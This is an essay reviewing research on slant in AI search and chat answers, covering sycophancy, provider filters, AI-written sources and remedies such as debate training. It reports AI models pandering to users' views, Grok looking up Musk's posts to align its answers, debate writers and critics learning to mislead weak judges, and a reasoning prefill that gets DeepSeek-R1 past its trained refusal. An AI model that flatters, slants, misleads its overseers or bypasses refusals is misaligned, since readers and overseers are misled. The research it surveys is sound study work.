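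Human or model judges who give an overall verdict can in principle reward balance, but like WebGPT's contractors, they usually can't see what the agent left out. Rewarding neutral wording isn't enough either. In the PoliFrameQA tests, training models to prefer less biased answers also made them drop many neutral facts.

### Leanings set by the provider

The company that provides a model can also influence its answers through training, standing instructions or filters on its output. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, came across a likely filter while testing an agent running on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They asked it about the media owner Jimmy Lai's 20-year prison sentence in Hong Kong. The agent searched the web and listed in its notes the charges, the closure of Lai's newspaper and condemnation from several governments. Its reply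 then broke off mid-sentence with the message "An unknown error occurred".

Kimi's replies were also interrupted when the researchers asked about research on censorship in Chinese models. One of those replies ended with a sentence in Chinese declining to answer for now and suggesting a change of topic. The researchers attribute the interruptions to Moonshot's servers. They tried only a few prompts on one agent, but this shows that a provider can block an answer after the search has worked, and that a user may mistake the block for a technical fault. Kimi's weights are public, so people who run it on their own computers could avoid a filter on the company's servers, but not a refusal that the model learned in training.

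Models can also learn to refuse during training. In their censorship research, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 would discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 if they made its reasoning begin with words such as "I know that". The model had the information but normally withheld it. They also found refusals in models from a range of providers. American models have leanings too. *Agents of Chaos* cites a study by Westwood and colleagues (2025) in which users perceived ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as left-leaning. Perceptions alone can't show whether a lean comes from a company's choices, the judges it hired or the training text.

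A provider can also influence what a model searches for. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering controversial questions, such as which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI said that the model, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that it had none and looked up what the company or Musk had said to align with them. The company then changed Grok's instructions. If that explanation is right, Grok gave Musk's views extra weight even though nobody had told it to consult them.

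## Effects on readers' beliefs and on the web

A slanted answer does little lasting harm unless readers keep believing it, let it guide their next question, or publish it on a page that another model later retrieves. WebGPT's warning about entrenchment depends on these effects.

### Search terms that match what people believe

People often let their beliefs shape their searches without meaning to. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) tested this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants, of whom 8,877 remained after exclusions.

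In one study, people wrote search terms on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned in one direction. The terms tended to match the writer's existing views, but only weakly (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was 0.34 among people who picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of this group said they had wanted to confirm what they believed, so most of the slant seems to have been unintentional.

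The researchers then assigned people at random to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards the two groups' beliefs differed on all six topics, by 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates and as much as 1.39 for nuclear energy. The pages themselves seem to have caused this, because when other participants saw identical balanced results about caffeine, it made no difference which phrase they thought had produced them. One-sided results also affected a real choice. Among Dutch students, 52% of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits took home a caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

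These experiments show that one-sided results can change beliefs, but not how much people's own search terms keep their beliefs in place. To test this, Leung and Urminsky had half of 751 people look up caffeine in their own words and gave the other half a balanced phrase to search. Earlier beliefs predicted later ones in both halves, with a coefficient of 0.64 for people who used their own words and 0.55 for the others. This difference was statistically significant but modest, so people held on to their views mostly for reasons other than their search terms.

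Searching again didn't help, although only 130 people took part in that study. Asking people beforehand how the opposite search might have changed their minds roughly halved the difference between the two groups, from 1.67 to 0.87 points.

### Narrow and broad answers from chatbots

A chatbot could reduce this problem by mentioning the other side unprompted. ChatGPT-3.5, which couldn't search the web, did so in its answers to the same one-sided phrases. But among 774 people who read these answers, beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy still differed by about half a standard deviation, depending on which phrase had produced the answer. Google's effect was much larger for nuclear energy, about the same for gas prices and smaller for crime.

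Leung and Urminsky also tested a browsing model, Microsoft's Bing with GPT-4, and again found that one-sided questions about caffeine led readers to different beliefs. They noticed that Bing sometimes removed the slant before searching, for example by turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons".

The researchers then built two chatbots on ChatGPT to test whether broader answers would help. The paper describes no search tool for either. Both answered people's own questions about age and mental ability in up to about 250 words. The researchers told one to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to cover pros and cons and several perspectives. The 793 participants did not know there were two versions.

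People who received broad answers ended up with a more positive view of how mental abilities change with age (3.98 against 3.40, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations). Both groups rated their answers about equally useful and relevant. In three experiments with a custom search engine, broader pages also changed beliefs, and people didn't find them less useful. In a separate survey of 101 people, 84% said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button.

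This is encouraging because a company could broaden its answers without annoying users. But the experiment didn't test whether the new beliefs were more accurate. A more positive view of ageing is an improvement only if the narrow answers had been too negative. Asking for pros and cons can also create false balance. Leung and Urminsky warn that broader results could expose some people to misinformation they would otherwise have missed.

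### Slant and flattery

AI summaries can influence people even when ordinary search results are on the same page. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. The summaries shifted readers' attitudes toward the side they stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries that stressed harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported. A summary at the top of the page had a slightly larger effect on attitudes than one in the middle.

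Real chatbots can be both slanted and flattering, which makes it hard to tell which of the two changes people's minds. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, a 2026 experiment, separated the two effects by varying whether AI search results favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank the candidates, and whether the messages were neutral or highly flattering. The slant strongly affected attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect of its own.

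Amirshahi and colleagues found a similar pattern in models answering health questions, where the page a model read affected its answers far more than the wording of the question did. If the same holds for readers, making a chatbot less fawning would help, but correcting what it includes and leaves out would help more.

Knowing something about the subject seems to offer some protection. People who had already come across ranked-choice voting were less affected by both slant and flattery, and in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, summaries of benefits influenced people more if they knew less about the issue. The role of trust is less clear, because trust in AI made people more receptive to summaries of benefits in the health experiment but less susceptible to slant in the voting experiment.

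### Conversations that follow the user

Chatbots encourage people to explain themselves rather than type a few keywords, as they would in a search engine. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether this leads people to ask for more of what they already believe. They gave 115 Americans a controversial topic, such as student debt, and had them search for information before writing a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used GPT-4 with or without references. All the systems drew on the same 47 documents per topic (18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral) and could not search the open web.

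For each person, the researchers took the share of queries that supported the person's existing view and subtracted the share that went against it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points with the conventional search engine, 15 with GPT-4 and 16 with GPT-4 plus references. People wrote more expressively to the chatbot, and one began by complaining that American colleges were overpriced and greedy.

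Even so, the chatbot didn't make people's stated attitudes more extreme or their essays more one-sided. Its neutral answers may have offset the slanted questions. The groups differed most clearly afterwards, when participants read one new article on each side. On a five-point scale, people who had used the conventional search engine agreed with the article on their own side 0.8 points more than with the opposing one. For the two chatbot groups, the gaps were 1.8 and 1.9 points. Comparing queries alone may understate the bias in conventional search, since its users clicked on more articles that supported their view than articles that opposed it.

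In a second experiment, the researchers gave some people a chatbot slanted toward their own view and others one slanted against it. With the agreeing chatbot, the difference between supporting and opposing queries was 43 points, compared with 16 for the neutral chatbot. Attitudes hardened slightly, though this could have been chance. People given the opposing chatbot noticed its slant, but people given the agreeing one rated it as hardly more biased than the neutral one. The opposing chatbot did little to make people's questions more balanced, although their essays became less one-sided.

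Those chatbots were instructed to be slanted. *AI Pandering* (2026) reports an audit of ChatGPT and Grok without such instructions. The researchers had language models play users who held different political views but never stated their ideology, in conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views.

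Both products can search the web, but a chatbot can adapt to its user in this way without searching. The audit simulated its users, so it measures what people with these views might be told but not how the answers would affect their beliefs. The differences in news recommendations may do the most to entrench users' views, since they could influence what people read after the conversation.

### How true examples can mislead

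A chatbot can reinforce a mistaken belief without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains this as a sampling problem. Suppose someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to find the rule behind them. They guess "numbers that go up by two", but the rule is "any even numbers". If a chatbot then offers 8, 10, 12, the example is correct, but it fits both rules and so doesn't show that the guess is wrong.

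The person may still treat the example as strong evidence. Suppose they think the two rules are equally likely, and that only one in ten examples of "any even numbers" would go up by two. One such example raises the odds of their guess from 1:1 to 10:1, or a 91% probability. A second raises them to 100:1. This reasoning would be sound if the chatbot had picked its examples at random. But if it picks examples to fit the guess, it would have offered the same ones whichever rule was right, so they should not change the odds.

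Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result. Let $h$ be a possible rule, $d_0$ what people have seen so far and $d_1$ an example that the chatbot picks to fit the user's guess. If people guess each rule as often as their beliefs say they should, then on average

$$E[P(h \mid d_0, d_1)] = P(h \mid d_0)$$

So a large group of such people would get no closer to the truth, although each of them could become very sure of a different rule. This could happen even if none of them were biased, as long as they wrongly assumed that the chatbot's examples were a fair sample.

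The researchers tested this on 557 people who played the number game with GPT-5.1, which did not search the web. Participants saw three sets of numbers, the first of which was 2, 4, 6. For each set, they made a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
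| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1's ordinary behaviour was about as unhelpful as deliberately confirming people's guesses. In a fifth group, the chatbot was prompted to flatter the user, with no instructions about which examples to choose, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. As in the voting experiment, the choice of information seems to have mattered more than the tone.

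The confidence figures call for some caution because 16% of the people who saw random sequences gave no final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. A number game is also much simpler than a debate about schools. But the same reasoning applies to a browsing model that looks for pages supporting a parent's suspicion about homework. Even if each page is accurate, the parent will learn much less from ten of them than it seems.

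### When AI answers correct beliefs

The strongest evidence that AI can correct beliefs comes from conversations designed to do so. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to each person. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, tested eight versions of the conversation, and the effect held up under most of the changes.

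*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* studies a situation closer to that of a browsing model. Within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, a language model talked with people who suspected, for example, that the shooting had been staged. Their belief fell by 0.38 standard deviations compared with people who discussed something else or read a fact sheet. The model can't have learned about the shooting in training, so its facts must have come from outside, as they do when a model searches.

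The same persuasive ability can also do harm. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards was as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories when instructed to do so as it was at lowering belief when instructed to do that.

People don't usually ask a search tool to change their minds, so studies of people looking up information are more relevant here. In trials with 2,858 people in total, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, found that using a chatbot increased belief in true political statements and reduced belief in false ones by as much as searching the internet did. The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers led the work, reports that this held for all four political issues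 tested, even when the chatbots had instructions to be more persuasive. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found much the same when they compared ChatGPT with Google on crime rates and vaccine safety.

These results count against the idea that chatbots generally leave people misinformed. They are weaker evidence against slant, because someone can get every true-or-false question right after reading a one-sided selection of facts. The trials also compared chatbots with people's own searching, so they can't show what a chatbot gains from being able to search.

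### What readers take from cited answers

People are more likely to notice a slanted or unsupported answer if they check it. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a large experiment in which adding references made people trust AI search results more, even when the references were wrong or invented. WebGPT's developers feared this kind of overreliance. The finding also fits the votes in Search Arena, where irrelevant citations helped an answer about as much as supporting ones.

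Few readers open the sources that would reveal the problem. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same low click rates as the Pew study. It also reports that people ended their browsing session more often after a page with an AI Overview, though some of them may have found what they needed.

Even so, cited AI answers don't necessarily narrow what people read about. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched *The Washington Post*'s website in October and November 2024. Some readers saw only ordinary search results, while others also saw an AI answer above the results that drew on the newspaper's archive and cited up to five articles.

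Readers with AI answers took in a wider range of topics. The ten most popular topics made up 36.7% of what the average reader consumed, compared with 40.7% without AI answers. Readers also had more in common with each other, consuming 69% more information on the topics that were most widely read without AI answers.

Most of these gains depend on counting every AI answer as read, even if the reader skipped it. When only the articles people opened were counted, individual readers showed no clear change in how widely they read, although they did turn to somewhat less popular topics. The researchers also inferred an answer's topics from the articles it cited. They measured topics but not opinions, so a reader could cover more subjects and still get a slanted account of each. All the articles came from a single newspaper, so the result may not apply to the open web.

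### AI-written pages among the sources

Browsing models now retrieve text that other language models wrote. For *Synthetic Sources?*, researchers submitted 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The four systems cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. The detection program Pangram classified about 16% of these as AI-written.

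AI-written pages made up 27.8% of Copilot's sources, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. They appeared on 28% of the websites whose pages the researchers could read, and the 25 most cited websites accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-written pages. Blocking a few well-known websites would therefore remove only a small part of the total.

The true share may be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts that people had written before 2022, but it missed about 31% of 105 recent articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news. But it can't distinguish a page that a model invented from one that a person researched and a model wrote up. AI-written text isn't necessarily inaccurate, and some of the pages Pangram flagged were on government sites or in a US government archive of medical papers.

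The audit also has no baseline. If 16% of all web pages on these subjects were AI-written, a system that chose pages at random would cite AI-written pages about 16% of the time. To show that AI search favours such pages, researchers would have to compare their share of its citations with their share of the pages it could have cited.

### Whether retrievers favour AI-written text

Laboratory tests can make that comparison, because researchers can give a retriever, the program that ranks documents for a query, two versions of the same passage. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections in which human-written passages had AI-written counterparts with the same meaning.

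They scored the top five results of each search. If $s_i$ is 1 when the result at rank $i$ is human-written and −1 when it is AI-written, the score is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i s_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

Higher ranks carry more weight in the score. If AI-written passages take the first two places and human-written ones the next three, the score is −0.11, which indicates a slight preference for AI text even though people wrote most of the results.

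Five of the retrievers had learned mainly from queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. All five had negative scores, meaning they favored AI text, ranging from −0.01 to −0.34, although a few could have been due to chance. The other eight gave mixed results, and some clearly preferred human text. When the researchers also trained three of these eight on relevance labels, the scores of all three shifted toward AI text. Contriever's score, for example, fell from 0.28 to 0.01 on one collection.

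The likely reason is that the passages people mark as relevant tend to read more smoothly than the rest, and so does AI-written text. A retriever can learn to treat smooth writing as a sign of relevance. But a passage's smoothness was only very weakly correlated with its ranking, so it can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers did not test Google or Bing, which also use signals such as links from other sites, so it is unclear how far their findings apply to those search engines. Simpler retrievers that match keywords don't consistently favour AI text, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

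### How a loop could narrow the web

The fear is of a loop in which a browsing model writes an answer, someone publishes it, a search engine indexes the page, and another model retrieves and cites it. One site in *Synthetic Sources?* comes close to showing this directly. The site describes itself as an AI-powered research tool, and 28 of its AI-written pages appeared among the citations. The other AI-written pages may have had nothing to do with AI search, and nobody traced where their claims came from.

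Even a complete loop would not necessarily narrow what the web says. Suppose a share $x_t$ of web pages about homework take the popular view that young children need it. Each year, pages that someone has copied from AI answers replace a share $a$ of the pages at random, and the answers multiply the odds of the popular view by $k$. Then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-a)\,x_t + a\,\frac{k x_t}{k x_t + 1 - x_t}$$

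If the answers favor the popular view exactly as much as the web does, $k$ is 1 and the view's share of pages stays the same. If they favor it less, its share falls. If 60% of pages start with the popular view, $a$ is 10% and $k$ is 1.5, the share reaches 69% after ten years and keeps rising. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that AI-written pages narrow the web only if the answers amplify a view, which they do in some experiments and not in others.

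A loop could mislead readers even when $k$ is 1. If ten sites publish AI rewrites of the same report, readers may count the ten links as independent support, as models often did in the tests by Metales and colleagues.

Some evidence suggests that AI answers are already more alike than ordinary search results. *The Rise of AI Search* examined 2.8 million search results collected in 2024 and 2025 and found less variety in the text of AI results than in ordinary ones, in every category of information. But summaries of the same facts should resemble each other, and this comparison doesn't show that variety is shrinking over time. To test that, researchers would have to repeat the same questions for several years, record when each cited page first appeared, and trace whether its claims began with a person or an earlier AI answer.

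## Proposed remedies and how well they work

Nakano and colleagues suggested reducing the biases they described in WebGPT through a better base model, a better training objective, limits on access, and careful design and documentation of applications. They also proposed debate, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim, to discourage WebGPT from quoting only the references that would persuade its judges.

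Base models have become much better since then, and some biases have shrunk along the way. GPT-5 gives in to confident false claims far less often than GPT-4 did. But newer and larger models were not consistently better at leaving out slanted facts. Developers now train search agents on questions with known answers and on rubrics, but neither necessarily rewards choosing sources fairly.

Access has instead widened, from a research system to products with billions of users. Nakano and colleagues also argued that developers should need stronger proof of safety before connecting more capable models to the web, even during training, and suggested "tripwire tests" to catch a model exploiting its access. As for documentation, companies now publish tests of political bias, though the best-known one leaves out web search.

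### Debate over one contested claim

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. They hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending one. Debate could also help with selective citation, because the opposing model can strengthen its case by finding studies that an answer left out.

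Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on 121 claims about COVID-19. One was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks do. The judge, a member of the public, first marks the claim true or false and rates their confidence from 0 to 100. One copy of GPT-4o then argues that the claim is true and another that it is false, both citing sources the researchers supplied. The judge can then question either copy. On masks, for example, the judge might ask whether the measurements came from masks that people were wearing. After three rounds of argument and questions, the judge gives a final verdict, a new confidence rating and reasons.

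For comparison, some sessions had a single adviser, which argued for an assigned answer that was right about half the time. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptics. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with similar gains in both groups. With the single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

That last average combines two large, opposite effects. In the paper's breakdown, advisers arguing for the right answer raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, and advisers arguing for the wrong one lowered it from 61% to 37%. On these figures, a single adviser would beat debate if it was right more than about 70% of the time. This estimate is rough because a model that chose its own side might argue differently. But browsing models are right more than 70% of the time on many factual questions, so debate probably helps most on the questions they often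 get wrong.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and unfamiliar topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no clear difference. The starting point was low partly because the researchers made sure that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. The final figure is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. They also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be chance.

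AI judges gained less from debate. It improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance. This matters for training, where developers often use a model as the judge because people would be too slow and expensive. Adding more judges raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% under a weighted vote but did not significantly help the models.

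### When a critic helps

An experiment on programming and logic problems suggests why debate helps some AI judges and not others. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

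Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Developers of a browsing product could therefore try a version without rebuttals, in which one model drafts the answer, another looks for what is missing, and a third decides whether the draft needs changing. In the experiment, an input that made a program fail proved that the program was wrong. The third model's job would be harder, because it would have to judge whether an omitted study on homework matters.

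Debate can also be used in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a smaller, weaker model as the judge. The model wrote a solution, a copy of it tried to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong, and the judge voted eight times. For example, if six votes favoured the solution, the model received a reward of 0.75 and its copy received 0.25.

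Without a critic, the writer learned to get wrong answers past the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the correct answers. Sustaining accuracy matters more than raising its peak by two points, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

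The critics had to be limited to 150 words or fewer. In early runs without a limit, they wrote at great length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long criticisms. A critic that learns to win can evidently mislead the judge, just as a writer can. None of these four papers tested the WebGPT developers' idea of rewarding a model for finding evidence that another model's answer leaves out.

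### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Political slant is often impossible to detect in a single answer. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5 responded to matching requests to criticise Christianity and Islam. It wrote a long list of harms done by Christianity, but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a more qualified critique. Either reply might be defensible by itself, so the double standard is visible only when the two are compared.

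The researchers built a test from 50 such pairs, including socialism and capitalism, and Obama and Reagan. Their "Sentiment Consistency" score measures how similarly a model frames the two topics in a pair, using a list of 38 techniques such as cherry-picking. "Helpfulness Consistency" measures whether the answers have substance. Despite its name, this score is an average over individual answers, so a model that is moderately helpful to everyone can score the same as one that helps only one side.

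They then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. For the prompts about framing, a judge compared each answer with one left-leaning and one right-leaning example and gave the most credit to answers midway between them. The reward multiplied balance by helpfulness:

$$r = r_{\text{balance}} \times r_{\text{helpfulness}}$$

An empty answer therefore got no credit, however neutral it was. This precaution is sensible because training against slant in the PoliFrameQA tests had also made models drop neutral facts. The table shows the results in percent. The last column is from a separate Anthropic test of whether a model treats opposing political requests alike.

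| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9 | 51.6 | 82 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5 | 95.1 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 | 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 78.8 | 82 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 53 |

The trained model had an advantage in the first two columns, because its training used the same list of techniques as the test. Anthropic's test is better evidence that the improvement generalises, because its prompts were very different from those used in training. The researchers also tried simply giving Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness. The models' framing became more balanced, but their answers became less helpful by about the same amount.

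All 50 pairs come from American or Western politics, and each test was a single question and answer. The test also didn't examine how models handle retrieved pages, so a model could pass it and still cite mostly one side's newspapers. Rewarding the midpoint is also a problem, because an answer halfway between two slanted ones is accurate only if the evidence supports it. Phan and colleagues intend the method for contested questions and say it should leave consensus positions alone, but someone still has to decide which questions are contested.

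### Considering the opposite assumption

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measure how far a user's stance moves a model when the user supplies no evidence. They ask a debatable question, such as whether video games make children smarter, and add a remark like "It is certainly the case" or its opposite. The score compares how often the model answers yes after each remark:

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{nudged toward yes}) + \tau}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{nudged toward no}) + \tau}$$

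Here $\tau$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A model that says yes 60% of the time after one remark and 30% after the other scores 0.30, and a model that ignores the remarks scores 0. The measure needs no answer key, so it can be used for questions like the one about homework.

The proposed remedy is a prompt with ten worked examples. Before answering each question, the model notes what the user suggests, what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, what general knowledge supports, and what it would answer with no suggestion. When users expressed certainty, the prompt lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02. A score of 1.40 means the model was about 25 times as likely to say yes after one remark as after its opposite. Most of the other models also scored near zero with the prompt, but Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which already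 tended to disagree with users, disagreed even more.

Simply telling models not to be sycophantic was much less reliable, and it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because models given the simple instruction had to reply with a single word, whereas the longer prompt gave them examples and room to reason. Some of the improvement with the longer prompt may come from reasoning in general, not from imagining the opposite remark.

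Earlier experiments on resisting pressure showed that a model that ignores its users may also ignore good evidence. Bhalla and Gligorić checked for this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicit evidence for or against each claim, and it still responded to that evidence. This is reassuring, but they report the check for only one model and tested only the final answer. A browsing model could go through the same steps before it searches, by listing what it would look up if the parent had asked why homework helps.

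### Checking the question first

The obvious remedy for a false presupposition is to check it. In the usual method, the model lists what the question takes for granted, checks each assumption against its memory or retrieved documents, and then either answers or corrects the user. If asked "Why does homework harm young children?", it would first check whether homework does harm them.

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) found that methods for catching false presuppositions in questions often make answers worse overall. Across four sets of questions, the methods that were better at catching them were generally worse at answering ordinary questions, because they also "corrected" true assumptions.

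Fact-checking was the weak point. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 94% of false presuppositions about people, places and works drawn from the database Wikidata, but also 24% of true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false presuppositions and 69% of the true ones. It did about as well without web search. The smaller models usually rejected even more of the true presuppositions. They seem to treat claims they can't confirm as false.

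How much this matters depends on how often people's questions contain false assumptions. The researchers read 100 real questions to chatbots and found that about 13 did. If each of the 100 questions makes one assumption, checking at Gemini's error rates on the Wikidata questions would catch about 12 of the 13 false assumptions and wrongly dispute about 21 of the 87 true ones. At Gemini's error rates on cancer, checking would wrongly dispute about 60 of the true ones.

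Wang and colleagues weighted their quality scores in the same proportions, 13% to 87%, and found that answering directly was the best method overall. Their weighting treats accepting a false assumption and disputing a true one as equally bad. If accepting a false one did much more harm, checking could still be worthwhile. The share of false assumptions is also uncertain, because 100 questions is a small sample and people may well be mistaken more often when they ask about medicine or law.

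A checker with only two options has to call an unconfirmed claim either true or false. With a third option, "unverified", the model could answer the question and mention what it could not confirm. That would probably avoid many needless corrections, but it would also let some false assumptions through with only a caveat.

### Neutral questions and searches on both sides

Another approach is to remove the user's opinion from the question. Bhalla and Gligorić found that statements and commands generally swayed models more than questions did. An experiment they cite, by Dubois and colleagues (2026), also found much more sycophancy in response to statements than to questions, particularly when users wrote in the first person. A system could therefore turn "I'm sure homework is harming my son" into "Does homework harm seven-year-olds?" before it searches. Leung and Urminsky noticed Bing doing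 something similar.

Rewriting has a drawback when the user is right, because it would remove correct suggestions, which helped the models in Xiao and Yu's experiment, along with wrong ones. It could also delete facts that only the user knows, such as that the boy is seven and spends two hours a night on homework. A well-designed system would keep those details and remove only the user's conclusion. It might also search with the neutral version but use the original wording to write the answer, so that someone who wants arguments for a speech still gets them.

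A model can also search for each side separately, although instructions to look for contrary evidence had mixed results in Xiao and Yu's tests. Even when such a search works, the model still has to combine the results into one answer without leaving out either side.

### Giving each document a turn

*MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this last step, modelled on a panel discussion. Given ten pages about homework, the system first plans a few topics, such as sleep, test scores and family time. For each topic, a moderator (a language model) picks the relevant pages and writes a question tailored to each one. The question for a school trial might be about reading scores, and the question for a parent's column might be about bedtimes.

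For each page, a separate call to the model then lists the points the page offers for "yes" and for "no". Because the model handles one page at a time, a long or forceful page can't crowd out the others. The points and their sources go into an outline, and the final summary is based on that outline.

Balepur and colleagues compared MoDS with giving GPT-4 all the documents in one prompt. On questions from a debate website, three-topic summaries cited 87% of the documents with MoDS and 59% with the single prompt. Within individual paragraphs, the figures were 61% and 28%. The 76 people who rated the summaries found them about equally readable, but gave MoDS 4.03 out of 5 for balance and the single prompt 3.55.

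The tests used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may need less help. A system can also cite a document without representing it fairly. Each document gets its own turn, so ten reprints of one news agency story would get ten turns unless the system removed copies first.

### When balance misleads

The main objection to all these remedies is that balance can give a weak claim more weight than it deserves. Balepur and colleagues accept this and restrict MoDS to questions where "yes" and "no" are equally valid, excluding questions such as "Is the earth flat?" They also assume that the documents are factual and written in good faith. Neither assumption is safe for the documents a commercial browsing model retrieves. Such a model also has to check whether a question is open before giving a balanced answer.

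One alternative is to cover each side in proportion to its support. Balepur and colleagues measured both kinds of balance. If $c_s$ is the share of cited documents that take side $s$ and $t_s$ is the target share, the distance from the target is

$$D = \sum_s c_s \ln\frac{c_s}{t_s}$$

The target for equal coverage is one half for each side, while the target for proportional coverage is each side's share of all the documents. If nine of ten pages say that homework does little for young children, an answer that cites one page from each side scores a perfect 0 for equal coverage but 0.51 for proportional coverage. An answer that cites all ten scores 0.37 for equal coverage and 0 for proportional coverage. The choice of measure matters most when the sources are lopsided. In the MoDS experiments, the larger side had on average only 62 to 65% of the documents, so a summary could do well on both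 measures.

Proportional coverage requires choosing what to count. Counting pages gives the most weight to whoever publishes the most. Counting independent studies is better, but someone still has to decide how much weight each one deserves.

The other alternative is to include a confidence level in the answer, with the reasons for it. For example, the answer could be that most trials find little benefit for children under eight, that confidence is moderate because the trials are small, and that one good study found otherwise. Readers then learn about the minority finding without mistaking it for half of the evidence. This also works for questions about the flat earth, where the answer can include why some people believe in it and still be clear that they are wrong.

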